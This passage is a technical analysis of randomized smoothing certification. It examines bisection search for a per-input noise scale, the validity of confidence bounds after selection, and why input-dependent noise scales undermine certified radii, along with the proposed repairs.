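These settings come from an earlier version of the paper, *QCRS* (Kung and Chen, 2023). The search ranges were 0.08 to 0.50 for networks trained at σ = 0.12, 0.15 to 0.70 for σ = 0.25, and 0.25 to 1.00 for σ = 0.50.

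The rule for two zero radii deserves a closer look. Kung and Chen call the stored direction "momentum", which suggests that the search keeps going the same way. The printed algorithm does the opposite and reverses the last move. That makes sense after a move up, because certificates usually vanish at heavy noise, so the peak must lie lower. It fails when two midpoints in a row give zero. Suppose the range is 0.25 to 1.00 and an input has no certificate above σ = 0.35. At the first midpoint, 0.625, both radii are zero and the search moves down. At 0.4375 both are zero again, so the search reverses and keeps the interval from 0.4375 to 0.625, which contains no certifiable noise scale. The training σ of 0.50 gives no certificate either, so the procedure abstains on an input that σ = 0.30 might certify. Always moving down would handle both cases, provided that certificates vanish only at heavy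 noise. (The released code may differ from the printed version.)

### One run by hand

Take the earlier one-dimensional example in which the input is at 0 and the base classifier is correct between −1.5 and 1.5, except between 0.1 and 0.15. The exact radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), with

p = 2Φ(1.5/σ) − 1 − Φ(0.15/σ) + Φ(0.1/σ).

The certified radius rises to a single peak of 1.098 at about σ = 0.766. The table shows the search from σ = 0.25 to 1.00, using exact radii instead of measured ones.

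| Step | Interval | Midpoint σ | Radius at σ − 0.05 | Radius at σ + 0.05 | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 to 1.000 | 0.625 | 0.987 | 1.077 | up |
| 2 | 0.625 to 1.000 | 0.813 | 1.098 | 1.082 | down |
| 3 | 0.625 to 0.813 | 0.719 | 1.074 | 1.098 | up |
| 4 | 0.719 to 0.813 | 0.766 | 1.092 | 1.093 | up |
| 5 | 0.766 to 0.813 | 0.789 | 1.096 | 1.088 | down |
| 6 | 0.766 to 0.789 | 0.777 | 1.094 | 1.091 | down |
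| 7 | 0.766 to 0.777 | 0.771 | 1.093 | 1.092 | down |

The last interval runs from 0.766 to 0.771, so the search takes its midpoint, 0.769. The radius there is 1.098, compared with 0.868 at the training σ of 0.50, so the final comparison keeps 0.769.

After three steps, the interval runs from 0.719 to 0.813, and every noise scale in it has a certified radius within 0.5% of the peak. The other four steps take 4,000 forward passes and barely increase the radius.

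### Convergence and computation

The convergence proof is short. Let W be the width of the starting interval, and suppose that the best noise scale σ* lies inside it. The first midpoint is at most W/2 from σ*, because no point of an interval is further than that from its middle. If the sign is right, the half that the search keeps contains σ* and has width W/2, so the second midpoint is at most W/4 away. Repeating the argument gives

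|σₜ − σ*| ≤ W/2ᵗ

for the midpoint σₜ tested at step t, provided all the signs before it are right. Kung and Chen take a width of 0.38 as their example, for which six steps give an error below 0.006.

This bound assumes that the search uses the sign of the slope at the midpoint. The algorithm instead uses the sign of R(σ + 0.05) − R(σ − 0.05), which can differ from the sign of the slope near the peak. On a strictly quasiconcave curve, this difference is positive when both noise scales lie to the left of the peak and negative when both lie to the right. When they straddle the peak, raising σ lowers the right-hand radius and raises the left-hand one, so the difference falls steadily and crosses zero exactly once. The search therefore converges to the σ at which the two radii are equal. That σ always lies within 0.05 of the peak, but not necessarily within 0.006. In the traced example it is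 only 0.003 from the peak. On a lopsided curve the gap can be much larger, and more steps will not eliminate it.

Each step takes 1,000 forward passes, so six steps take 6,000, or 6% of the 100,000 needed for certification. If the final comparison also uses 500 samples per noise scale, the total is 7,000, which fits the 7% increase in running time that Kung and Chen measured. The range from 0.25 to 1.00 needs a seventh step.

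They describe the search as far faster than a grid, since a grid of N candidates takes N measurements and bisection takes about log₂ N steps. Their 24-point grid took 155.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, almost exactly 24 times the 6.50 seconds of a single certification, so it evidently used the full 100,000 samples for every candidate. With 500 samples each, 24 candidates would take 12,000 passes, only about twice as many as bisection. Bisection has a larger advantage over finer grids. A spacing of 0.01 over a range of 0.75 takes 76 candidates and 38,000 passes.

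Gradient ascent needs stronger conditions than bisection to converge at a comparable rate. The bound given earlier for strongly concave curves guarantees that the distance to the peak halves at every step only if L, the fastest rate at which the slope falls, is at most 5/3 of μ, the slowest. Bisection guarantees the same halving on any strictly quasiconcave curve and needs no step size. But both guarantees assume perfect measurements.

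### The probability and price of a wrong sign

Let D be the true difference between the two radii and s the standard error of the measured difference. If the error is roughly normal, the sign is wrong with probability

Φ(−|D|/s).

The standard error s of the difference combines the standard errors of the two radii, each of which is σ√(p(1 − p)/n)/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at its own noise scale. At the first step of the traced run, with 500 votes at each scale, the radii have standard errors of 0.057 and 0.062, so s is 0.084. The true difference is 0.089, slightly more than one standard error, and the sign is wrong about 14% of the time. Using Clopper–Pearson bounds in place of observed shares barely changes this error rate. The rate is 43% at the second step and 39% at the third. From the fourth step onwards it is between 46% and 49%, so the search chooses its direction little better than a random guess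 would.

The chance that all seven signs are right is only about 2%, but the loss is small. If the first sign is right, the search stays between 0.625 and 1.00, where the radius is never more than 7% below the peak. If the first sign is wrong, the interval becomes 0.25 to 0.625, and no later measurement can bring the search back above 0.625. Later signs mostly point upwards, so the search usually ends a little below 0.625, where the radius is at least 5% below the peak.

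On a concave curve one can bound the price of such a mistake. The slope between the midpoint and the peak is on average no steeper than D/2τ, where τ is the step of 0.05, so a wrong sign loses at most D/2τ times the distance to the peak. A large loss therefore requires a large D, which makes the mistake unlikely. The product of the loss and its probability is largest when D is about three quarters of s, and it cannot exceed

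0.17 · (s/2τ) · (W/2ᵗ)

at step t. In the traced example this is 0.054 at the first step, 5% of the peak radius, and 0.002 at the sixth. The limit halves at every step, apart from small changes in s, so samples are worth most at the beginning.

A quasiconcave curve that isn't concave can rise, level off almost completely and then rise steeply again. At a midpoint on the level stretch, the estimated sign of the slope is nearly random, even though the peak may be far away and much higher.

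Work on choosing among a few fixed noise scales offers some evidence that near-misses matter less than large mistakes. Sun and colleagues trained their network for predicting σ with soft labels, which weight each candidate in proportion to the exponential of its radius. If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle candidate gets 71% of the weight. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 36%, because a wrong choice would reduce the radius by only 0.1. Training with these labels made the network pick the exact best σ less often, but fewer inputs lost a large part of their radius, and certified accuracy improved at nearly all radii.

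### Does the search find the best σ for 95% of inputs?

Kung and Chen estimate that the search finds the best σ for 95% of inputs. For each image, they computed the share of tested noise scales at which the slope had the right sign, separately on each side of the peak. Both shares averaged more than 0.99. They assumed that each step is right with probability 0.99 and that the search takes five steps, which gives 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

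The estimate is rough even if its assumptions are accepted. The paper's cost analysis uses six steps, which would give 94%. For curves that passed at all 20 tested scales, the paper reports a lower confidence limit of 0.86 on each side's share, and 0.86⁵ is only 0.47. That limit is also too high, because it corresponds to 20 successes in 20 trials on each side, whereas the 20 scales are divided between the two sides. With ten on each side, the limit would be 0.74.

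Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that wrong signs are spread evenly over images. On the CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.25, 161 of 164 measured curves (98%) had no wrong sign. A search using those same signs would succeed on all 161, so the independence assumption makes the estimate too low for these curves.

The choice of 0.99 is a more serious problem. It comes from radii measured with 100,000 samples, so it reflects the shape of the curves and leaves out most of the sampling error in a search with 500. It also averages over noise scales spread across the range, while bisection makes most of its measurements near the peak, where the sign of the slope is least reliable. Each step draws fresh samples, so the sampling errors are independent and the probabilities can be multiplied, provided the right one is used for each midpoint. For the traced example, this gives the 2% above.

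The figure of 95% is therefore far too optimistic as a claim about finding σ to within 0.01 for an input like this one. A claim about getting close to the largest radius would be much easier to defend. Kung and Chen also plot the chosen σ for a few images beside the result of a grid search. The values are close, but the plot doesn't show the average error or the distribution of lost radius.

### The measuring step and the search range

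In the ablation, the average certified radius was 0.572 with a measuring step of 0.05 and 0.640 with 0.1. The shorter step does worse because it reduces the difference between the two measured radii but hardly changes the standard error of that difference, so the sign of the slope is wrong more often. At the first midpoint of the traced run, the sign is wrong 30% of the time with a step of 0.05, 14% with 0.1 and 1.3% with 0.2.

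Measuring the radii further apart can move the balance point further from the peak. Doubling the search range adds only one step, but it makes the first midpoint more important.

### Remedies from the theory of noisy search

The simplest remedy is to take more samples where mistakes do the most harm. Taking 2,000 votes per noise scale instead of 500 lowers the chance of a wrong first sign in the traced run from 14% to 1.7%. This adds 3,000 forward passes, but dropping the last three steps would offset them.

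One can also let the data decide how long to sample. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation*, repeat a noisy measurement at one point and keep a running total of the signs, counting +1 for up and −1 for down. They stop after m signs if the total lies at least

√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

from zero. The resulting direction is wrong with probability at most γ/2, however long the test runs. Here one sign would take 1,000 forward passes. With γ = 0.1, the first midpoint of the traced run would need roughly 20 signs, or 20,000 passes. The fourth would need hundreds of thousands of signs, because its two radii are almost equal. Near the peak such a test practically never ends, so it would need a limit, after which the search could simply stop. Adding up votes is also more efficient than adding up signs, as the 2,000-vote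 calculation shows.

Probabilistic bisection keeps a probability density for the location of the peak instead of permanently discarding half of the interval. The density starts uniform, and the algorithm always measures the sign of the slope at the median. If a sign is right with probability c, the algorithm multiplies the density by 2c on the side the sign points to and by 2(1 − c) on the other side.

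Suppose the first sign in the traced run wrongly points down, and take c = 0.86. Ordinary bisection would discard everything above 0.625, but this search leaves that part with 14% of the probability. The next measurement is at 0.468, where the sign will almost certainly point up. The search then measures at 0.559 and, after another upward sign, at 0.612. A third upward sign corrects the initial error by moving the median to 0.737, close to the peak.

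If c is constant and above one half, the medians approach the true point exponentially fast. But c falls towards one half near the peak of a radius curve, and Frazier and colleagues developed their repeated test for this case. The error of their method still shrinks exponentially in the number of points tested, and almost as fast as 1/√T in the total number of measurements T. 1/√T is the usual rate for stochastic approximation, which takes many small steps guided by noisy values. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) treats signs whose reliability is unknown and depends on location. *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (2018) adds a spatial model of that reliability, which suits radius curves because their signs become less reliable towards the peak.

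Kiefer and Wolfowitz proposed the classic stochastic approximation method for finding a maximum in 1952. Applied to the noise scale, it would update

σₖ₊₁ = σₖ + aₖ · (R(σₖ + cₖ) − R(σₖ − cₖ))/2cₖ,

with measured radii on the right. The distance cₖ shrinks over time so that the balance point approaches the peak, and aₖ shrinks so that sampling errors average out, but slowly enough that the search can still travel any distance. One bad measurement moves σ a little and later ones can correct it. The price is that someone has to choose both sequences, and Frazier and colleagues warn that poor choices slow stochastic approximation down. With a budget of six or seven measurements, its long-run rate also says little about how well it would do.

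Nobody appears to have applied probabilistic bisection or Kiefer–Wolfowitz steps to the noise scale of a smoothed classifier. Adaptive sampling in randomized smoothing has been used to save samples at a given σ, not to search for a better σ. *RRISE* reviews methods that stop sampling once the radius is stable or give easy inputs fewer samples, and *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) aims to estimate the radius from far fewer samples. Sun and colleagues found that 100 samples per candidate were enough to label their training images with little loss in the final certified accuracy. That result doesn't carry over directly to bisection, because a network trained on thousands of labels can average out their errors, while a search on one input cannot.

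### Sample budgets and second peaks

Even if every sign agreed with the expected measurements, the search would find the best σ for 500 samples, while certification uses 100,000. Away from the sample ceiling, the certified radius is roughly

σΦ⁻¹(p) − 3.1σ√(p(1 − p)/n)/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

The deduction is about 14 times as large with 500 samples as with 100,000. At the peak of the traced curve, the radius after the deduction is about 0.89 with 500 samples and 1.08 with 100,000. The deduction affects the search because it varies with σ and p. For a flat boundary, it is smallest where p is about 0.94. At larger p, more noise reduces the deduction, so a search with few samples is biased toward too much noise. At smaller p, less noise reduces it, so the bias is toward too little.

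In the traced example, p is about 0.92 at the peak, and using 500-sample bounds lowers the balance point by only about 0.01. The bias is larger for inputs whose noisy copies nearly all agree, which are often the easy inputs with the largest radii. For these inputs, the sample ceiling pushes the search upwards, as in the earlier interval example. More bisection steps cannot correct this bias, but more samples or a looser confidence level during the search can reduce it.

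Between 2% and 10% of the measured curves, depending on the network, failed the quasiconcavity test. On a curve with two peaks, bisection never compares their heights. Suppose the radius peaks at 0.9 when σ = 0.35, falls to 0.5 at 0.55, rises to 0.6 at 0.75 and then falls again. If the search starts with the interval from 0.25 to 1.00, the first midpoint is 0.625, where the curve is rising. The search moves to larger σ and ends near 0.75 with a radius of 0.6, a third below the maximum.

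Because of the final comparison with the training σ, the result can't be worse than leaving σ alone, apart from sampling error. The comparison does not recover the higher peak unless the training σ lies near it. Measuring five or six widely spaced candidates first and bisecting only around the best one would find the higher peak in many of these cases. This would take about 3,000 more forward passes, or fewer if the bisection starts from a narrower interval. It would still miss a narrow peak between two candidates. As in a grid search, one would also have to fix the class before comparing radii.

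## Keeping the confidence level valid after the search

The Clopper–Pearson bound keeps its failure probability α only for a noise scale chosen before sampling. A search measures radii at several noise scales, and the largest radius often owes some of its size to sampling error, so reporting it as the certified radius can raise the failure probability above α.

### Why the largest radius is too large

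Suppose the base classifier has a flat boundary at distance 0.5 from the input, and the search tries 24 noise scales evenly spaced from 0.25 to 1.00. The exact radius is 0.5 at every scale. If each radius is estimated from the observed vote shares, with 500 votes per scale, its standard error is between about 0.03 and 0.06. The largest of the 24 estimates is typically about 0.58.

Confidence bounds shrink this error without removing it. Take 100,000 samples at each scale and compute each certified radius at α = 0.001. Each one exceeds 0.5 with probability of about 0.001. If one does, it is larger than all the valid radii, so the search is certain to pick it. With independent samples, the chance of reporting too large a radius is

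1 − 0.999²⁴ ≈ 0.024,

or 24 times the stated failure probability. A short simulation can check this. For each σ, draw a count from a binomial distribution with 100,000 trials and probability Φ(0.5/σ), convert it to a certified radius, and keep the largest. In 10,000 repetitions, roughly 240 of the largest radii should exceed 0.5, compared with about 10 for a single preset σ.

The invalid radii are usually only about 0.001 too large, or about 0.01 with 500 samples per scale. The flat boundary is also the worst case. If one noise scale is clearly better than the rest, the search selects it regardless of sampling error, and the failure probability stays near 0.001. But radius curves are nearly level around their peaks, where a search takes many of its measurements.

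### Fresh samples or a divided failure probability

The simplest remedy is to draw new samples once σ is fixed and compute the certificate from those alone. Whatever σ the search returned, the new votes are independent of the reasons for choosing it, so the usual bound fails with probability at most α. The search itself can then use soft scores, raw vote shares or a loose confidence level. It can also choose the class, provided that it does so before the final count. (Whether a perturbed input would get the same σ is a separate problem, which fresh samples do not solve.)

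The final radius will often be smaller than the one measured during the search, because the search favors values of σ whose sampling errors happened to inflate the radius, and the new samples are independent of that choice. Trying another σ after a disappointing certificate and reporting the better of the two would reintroduce this selection bias.

The other remedy keeps the search samples but divides the failure probability α equally among the k candidates, so each certified radius uses α/k. The chance that any of the k bounds fails is then at most α, even if the candidates share noise vectors, so the largest radius is safe to report. The table shows how this division lowers the sample ceiling for a total α of 0.001.

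| Candidates | Failure probability for each | Ceiling, 500 samples | Ceiling, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.21σ | 3.81σ |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 2.17σ | 3.79σ |
| 24 | 0.000042 | 2.05σ | 3.72σ |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 2.00σ | 3.68σ |

For 24 candidates, α^(1/n) becomes (0.001/24)^(1/100,000), or about 0.999899, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.72. The correction shrinks the certified radius by 2.4% when the vote is unanimous and by less for most other votes. When σ = 0.5 and the top class gets 90% of the votes, the radius falls from 0.632 to 0.630.

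Computation is a much larger drawback, since every candidate needs enough samples for a good certificate. Searching with 500 samples at each of 24 scales and then certifying with 100,000 fresh samples takes 112,000 forward passes. Dividing those passes evenly among the 24 candidates would give each about 4,670 and lower the ceiling on the certified radius to 2.85σ. Fresh samples are therefore the better choice unless the search has already taken full-sized samples at every scale.

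Dividing α also works for bisection, which uses earlier results to decide where to measure next. If each measurement draws new samples, a seven-step search with 14 measurements can use α/14 for each. If the search reuses the same noise vectors throughout, it must divide α by the number of scales it could have reached, up to 254.

### The final comparison in bisection

Kung and Chen's bisection ends by comparing the σ it finds with the training σ. Their algorithm and implementation details don't specify which samples are used for the comparison and the certificate, but the published results rule out some possibilities.

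The search added only about 7% to the running time, so the comparison cannot have used 100,000 samples at both scales. The reported radii also cannot come from 500 samples. At α = 0.001, 500 samples certify a radius of at most 2.21σ, or 2.21 at the largest scale searched (σ = 1.00), but about 1% of images had a certified radius of at least 2.25. Most likely, the search compared scales using few samples and then ran one full certification. If that certification used fresh samples, its confidence level still holds.

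A 500-sample comparison can still pick the worse of the two scales, and when all votes agree at both scales, it always picks the larger one. Fully certifying both scales at α/2 would avoid this and reduce the radius only slightly, but it would nearly double the running time.

Kung and Chen's grid search is more questionable. Its running time matches 24 full certifications, which leaves no time for a 25th with fresh samples, so the radius it reports for each input appears to be the largest of 24 certificates. Unless they divided α among the 24, the true failure probability could be as high as 24α, or 2.4%. This error would have slightly favoured the grid, which still had a smaller average certified radius than bisection.

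### Saving samples in the certificate

Once σ is fixed, many inputs need far fewer than 100,000 samples. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) choose the sample size for each input so that the certified radius falls by no more than a set amount. Their procedure first computes a table of the sample size needed at each value of p. For each input, it then takes a pilot sample of 1,000, computes a two-sided confidence interval for p, and uses the larger of the sample sizes listed for the two ends of the interval.

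With probability at least 1 − α, the chosen sample size keeps the expected loss of radius within the limit, where the expected loss is the loss when the observed vote share equals p. On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1.0, a limit of 0.05 reduced the average sample size from 100,000 to about 26,000 and the running time from 962 minutes to 250. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when every image got 26,000 samples. Inputs with small radii are affected most, because a loss of 0.05 may be their whole radius. Accuracy at radius 0 was 40.6%, compared with 41.0% with equal sample sizes.

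The printed algorithm uses the pilot votes to choose the sample size, then counts them again in the final bound. This is a statistical flaw because the sample size should be fixed beforehand. The effect is probably small, and leaving the pilot votes out of the final count would remove it with at most 1,000 extra samples. After a search for σ, the pilot could require no new samples, since the search has already collected votes near the chosen scale.

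Voráček calls this rule for allocating samples heuristic and offers a rigorous alternative, the confidence sequence, which gives an interval for p after every sample. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain p, so one can check the result at any time and decide whether to continue sampling.

One construction updates the interval only when the number of samples reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and allows the K-th update a failure probability of α/(K(K + 1)), so that the total is α. The other uses a hypothetical gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p had a particular value. If the odds are fair, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α times the starting stake is at most α. The construction therefore rules out any value of p for which the money would have reached that level.

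Voráček measured how many samples it took on CIFAR-10 to decide whether an input can be certified at a given radius. The comparison method, by Horváth and colleagues, uses 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples in turn, allotting α/4 to each attempt.

| Radius | Horváth and colleagues | Doubling sequence | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
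| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

These savings apply when testing whether a preset radius can be certified. Most inputs are far from the threshold, so a few hundred votes are enough to decide. Stopping early helps little when the goal is the largest possible radius, because that requires measuring p precisely. Sampling until the interval for p was narrower than 0.01 took about 200,000 samples on average with either sequence, twice the usual number.

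Confidence sequences could also combine the search with the certificate. With 24 candidates, each would get its own sequence at α/24. The search would drop a candidate once the upper confidence bound on its radius fell below another candidate's lower bound, and the surviving candidate could keep all its votes for the certificate. At 131,072 samples, the doubling sequence could certify a radius of at most 3.67σ, against 3.88σ for a single preset σ and sample size. The search might take many samples to separate candidates near the peak, where the choice between them hardly affects the radius.

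Voráček's randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson bound tightens the bound without directly saving samples. It draws a number w uniformly between 0 and 1, and for a unanimous vote the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n). With 100,000 samples and w = 0.5, this raises the ceiling on the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. If w is at most α, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite, which is how the method uses up its full failure probability. The bound is valid at the full α only if w is drawn once. Redrawing w until the radius looks good, or drawing it separately for 24 noise scales and keeping the largest radius, is another form of selection and requires dividing α.

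### Radius estimates without noisy copies

*RRISE* and the Laplace-bridged method, both from 2026, estimate the radius without running the network on thousands of noisy copies of the input. They could reduce the computation a search needs if their estimates rank the noise scales correctly.

*RRISE* fine-tunes a copy of the base classifier to predict, from the clean image, how the votes on noisy copies would divide. It then subtracts a fixed offset δ from the predicted top-class probability q. It sets δ by comparing predictions with lower bounds from sampling on a separate set of inputs. One forward pass gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

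The guarantee is weaker than the one from sampling. It limits the share of failures over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it does not cover an input an attacker picked because the prediction is wrong there. The main experiments also allow a failure probability of 0.25 instead of 0.001. At that level, certified accuracy at radius 0 was within 0.84 percentage points of sampling with 10,000 copies on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25, the reported radii go no higher than 0.175. Large radii are harder for this method because the offset δ limits them to σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ), which would be 1.64σ for an offset of 0.05.

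Each *RRISE* network serves one noise scale. Generating the training data for one scale on CIFAR-10 takes about 500 million forward passes, so the method saves computation over sampling 10,000 noisy copies per query only after roughly 50,000 queries. Its developers suggest a network that takes σ as an input but have not built one. Such a network could be used to choose σ, with fresh samples certifying the result. Since it would learn from real votes, it could in principle reproduce the peak of the radius curve. Sun and colleagues choose σ more directly, with a network trained to predict the best value.

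The Laplace-bridged method of Lin and colleagues approximates the network as linear near the input. A formula then gives the approximate distribution of the network's outputs under noise, using one forward pass and the derivatives of the network's features. The method approximates the class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and draws 100,000 samples from it. This took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 seconds for ordinary sampling. The noise scale σ appears only in the formula, so trying another value needs no further pass through the network.

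This method's radii are not valid certificates for the smoothed classifier, because the Clopper–Pearson bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution but not the error from replacing the network. A theorem in the paper bounds the error of the Dirichlet step, up to a constant that nobody has computed, but assumes that the linear approximation holds. At σ = 0.5, noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, which is large for a linear approximation.

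The published results show how large the error can be. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the method's reported certified accuracy is 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0, compared with 8.4% and 0% for ordinary sampling. Sampling error with 100,000 votes is far too small to explain the gap.

Using the method only to choose σ would keep the certificate valid, because fresh samples would still certify the result, but the chosen σ might not be a good one. With two classes, a linear approximation has a flat boundary, so its exact radius does not depend on σ. The method also accounts for uncertainty in the network's last layer, which acts like the softened boundary in the earlier example and makes the estimated radius rise with σ. The approximation leaves out the shapes that make the true radius peak at some σ, such as pockets of error near the input.

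Bisection adds only about 7,000 forward passes to the 100,000 used for a full certification, so even a perfect estimate would save little. The saving would matter more with input-specific sample sizes. Chen, Li and colleagues needed about 22,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5 with a loss limit of 0.05, so a 7,000-pass search would take about a quarter of the total.

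## Why a separate noise scale for each input breaks the guarantee, and how it is repaired

Fresh samples make a certificate valid at the noise scale the search chose. The guarantee can still fail, because a perturbed copy of the input may get a different noise scale.

Tuning selects a noise scale σ(x) for each input x. The smoothing theorem covers the predictions at x and x + δ when both use σ(x). Under attack, however, the deployed classifier receives only x + δ, so it uses σ(x + δ) and cannot reuse σ(x). The certified radius therefore holds for a classifier with its noise scale fixed at σ(x), but the deployed classifier's prediction may change within that radius. A certificate is called sound if such a change cannot happen, except with the permitted failure probability.

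### An example on a line

Suppose the base classifier returns class A between −1 and 1 and class B elsewhere. The system chooses the class by a vote at σ = 0.25, then picks whichever of σ = 0.25 and σ = 3 gives that class the larger exact radius.

At the input 1.5, the vote goes to B, with a radius of 0.50 at σ = 0.25 and 2.20 at σ = 3, where 77% of the noisy copies land outside the interval. The system picks σ = 3 and certifies B for every input between −0.70 and 3.70. At the input 0, the vote goes to A at σ = 0.25, with a radius of 0.96, but A would get only 26% of the votes at σ = 3. The system therefore keeps σ = 0.25 and returns A, although 0 lies inside the range certified for B.

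The theorem still holds for a fixed σ. If σ stayed at 3, the classifier would return B at 0. But the deployed classifier changes σ with the input, and its answer switches from B to A near 1. That is only about 0.5 away from 1.5, so the reported radius is more than four times too large. Taking more samples would not help, because the example already uses exact probabilities.

Súkeník and colleagues give a similar counterexample for gradient ascent. The base classifier returns one class inside a disc of radius 1 and another outside, and the input lies 50 units from the centre. With enough steps, σ grows until the certified radius exceeds 50 and the certified region includes the centre. But at the centre, an ascent from σ = 0.25 would lower σ and return the disc's class, contradicting the certificate. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the later version of their paper and add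 a repair.

### Two noise scales in high dimensions

To test whether a certificate could allow for the change in σ, Súkeník and colleagues repeated the worst-case argument of the smoothing theorem with σ₀ at x and a different σ₁ at x + δ. As before, the proof uses only the fact that the base classifier returns the top class with probability p on noisy copies of x.

With equal scales, the most damaging classifier has a flat boundary. With unequal scales, the ratio of the two noise densities also depends on the distance from a centre, so the boundary becomes a sphere. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the wrong class fills a ball centred at

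x + δ · σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²),

which lies beyond x + δ on the line from x. If σ₁ is larger, the wrong class fills everything outside a ball. As the two scales approach each other, the centre moves off to infinity and the sphere flattens into the familiar plane.

The guarantee can fail even at δ = 0, where the input hasn't moved and only σ has changed. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999 at σ₀ = 0.50, the wrong class may hold 0.1% of the noisy copies. In the worst case, those copies fill a ball of radius 26.6 around the image, just short of the typical noise length of 27.7 ± 0.35. Lowering σ shortens the noise, so more copies fall in the ball: about 6% at σ₁ = 0.49, slightly more than half at 0.48, and about 96% at 0.47. A 4% reduction in σ can therefore change the classifier's answer.

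The cause is the same concentration of noise lengths that prevents reusing samples at another noise scale. With d coordinates, nearly all noise vectors lie in a thin shell of radius σ√d, so the votes at one scale provide very little information about the votes at a slightly different scale.

The theorem gives a limit in closed form. Let t = (σ₁/σ₀)², with σ₁ below σ₀. No perturbed input that uses σ₁ can be certified if

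ln t + 1 − t < 2 ln(1 − p)/d.

The proof uses a ball that contains just over half of the noise's probability at σ₁. By a standard tail bound, the same ball contains at most (t e^(1−t))^(d/2) of the probability at σ₀. If this bound is less than 1 − p, every point in the ball can belong to the wrong class without contradicting the votes at x, and that class then wins at σ₁. The table gives the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that the theorem does not rule out.

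| p | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

The last row corresponds to a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples, so greater agreement cannot loosen the limit much further within the usual sampling budget. The true limits are slightly stricter. For CIFAR-10 at p = 0.999, computing the probabilities directly gives 0.961 instead of 0.953.

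These ratios are only the minimum for certifying anything at all. For scales this close together, a simple approximation gives the distance at which a perturbed input using σ₁ can still be certified:

√(R² − 2d(σ₀ − σ₁)²).

R is the ordinary exact radius at σ₀. Changing σ reduces the distance that can be certified as if the input had also moved by √(2d) times that change, at right angles to δ. For CIFAR-10 this factor is 78, and in the example above R is 1.55. If the perturbed input gets σ₁ = 0.49, the distance that can be certified falls to 1.33. To certify a distance of 1.0, σ₁ must be at least 0.485. On ImageNet the factor is 549, so a change of 0.003 in σ reduces the distance to zero.

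Tuning changes σ by far more than this. The 16 candidates in the stepwise search of Chen and colleagues are at least 3% apart, so on ImageNet moving to the next candidate is enough to rule out a certificate. This does not prove that real networks change their answers when σ changes slightly. A neural network is unlikely to have the damaging ball as its decision region, but the votes at x cannot exclude it.

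### Letting the noise scale vary slowly

The first repair, by Súkeník and colleagues, works within these limits. It requires that ln σ change by at most r per unit of distance, a property they call semi-elasticity. At distance R from x, the noise scale must then lie between σ(x)e^(−rR) and σ(x)e^(rR). They prove that the worst case is at one of these two extremes, so the procedure only checks those. The certified radius is the largest R at which the probability of the wrong class stays below one half for both.

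Their function raises σ for images far from the training data:

σ(x) = σ_b exp(r(D(x) − m)).

Here σ_b is a base value, D(x) is the average distance to the 20 nearest training images, and m is a constant set to 5 for CIFAR-10. Moving an image by one unit changes D by at most one, which gives the required bound on ln σ. The idea is that isolated images tend to lie far from a decision boundary and can tolerate more noise.

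Even slow variation in σ reduces the certified radius. Setting the change in σ to σrR in the approximation above gives a radius of about R₀/√(1 + 2dσ²r²), where R₀ is the radius for constant σ. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01, the radius shrinks by 0.4% at σ = 0.12 and by 7% at σ = 0.50. With r = 0.02, it shrinks by 21% at σ = 0.50. This agrees with the experiments, in which the method raised certified accuracy at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but generally lowered it at 0.50. Most of the improvement came from changes in the sample ceiling for some images. Accuracy at radius 0 did not change significantly at any of the three scales.

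When r is this small, σ hardly varies between inputs. Two CIFAR-10 images are at most 55.4 apart, the distance from all black to all white, so with r = 0.01 the largest σ is at most 1.74 times the smallest, whereas the best scales for cats and cars differ by more than a factor of two. In the experiments, σ averaged only about 5% above its base value. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that the relative difference in σ between two typical images must shrink like 1/√d as resolution increases, even though the images also lie further apart.

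The method adds at most five seconds to a 15-second certification on CIFAR-10. It does not yet work on ImageNet, where the formulas become numerically unstable.

### Remembering past inputs

Alfarra and colleagues keep the freely tuned σ and use a memory to enforce the certificates. The system stores every input it has classified, along with its class and certified ball. It compares each new input with the stored balls of other classes and applies two rules.

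- If the new input lies inside such a ball, the system returns the stored class and shrinks the new ball to fit inside the old one.
- If the new input lies outside but the balls overlap, the system keeps the new class and shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap.

In the example on a line, the memory makes the answers depend on the order of the queries. If 1.5 arrives first, the system stores the label B for the interval from −0.70 to 3.70. When 0 arrives, it returns B with a radius of 0.70, although tuning at 0 gives A. An attacker can therefore get B at 0 by sending 1.5 first. If 0 arrives first, the system returns A with a radius of 0.96, and the radius at 1.5 then shrinks from 2.20 to 0.54.

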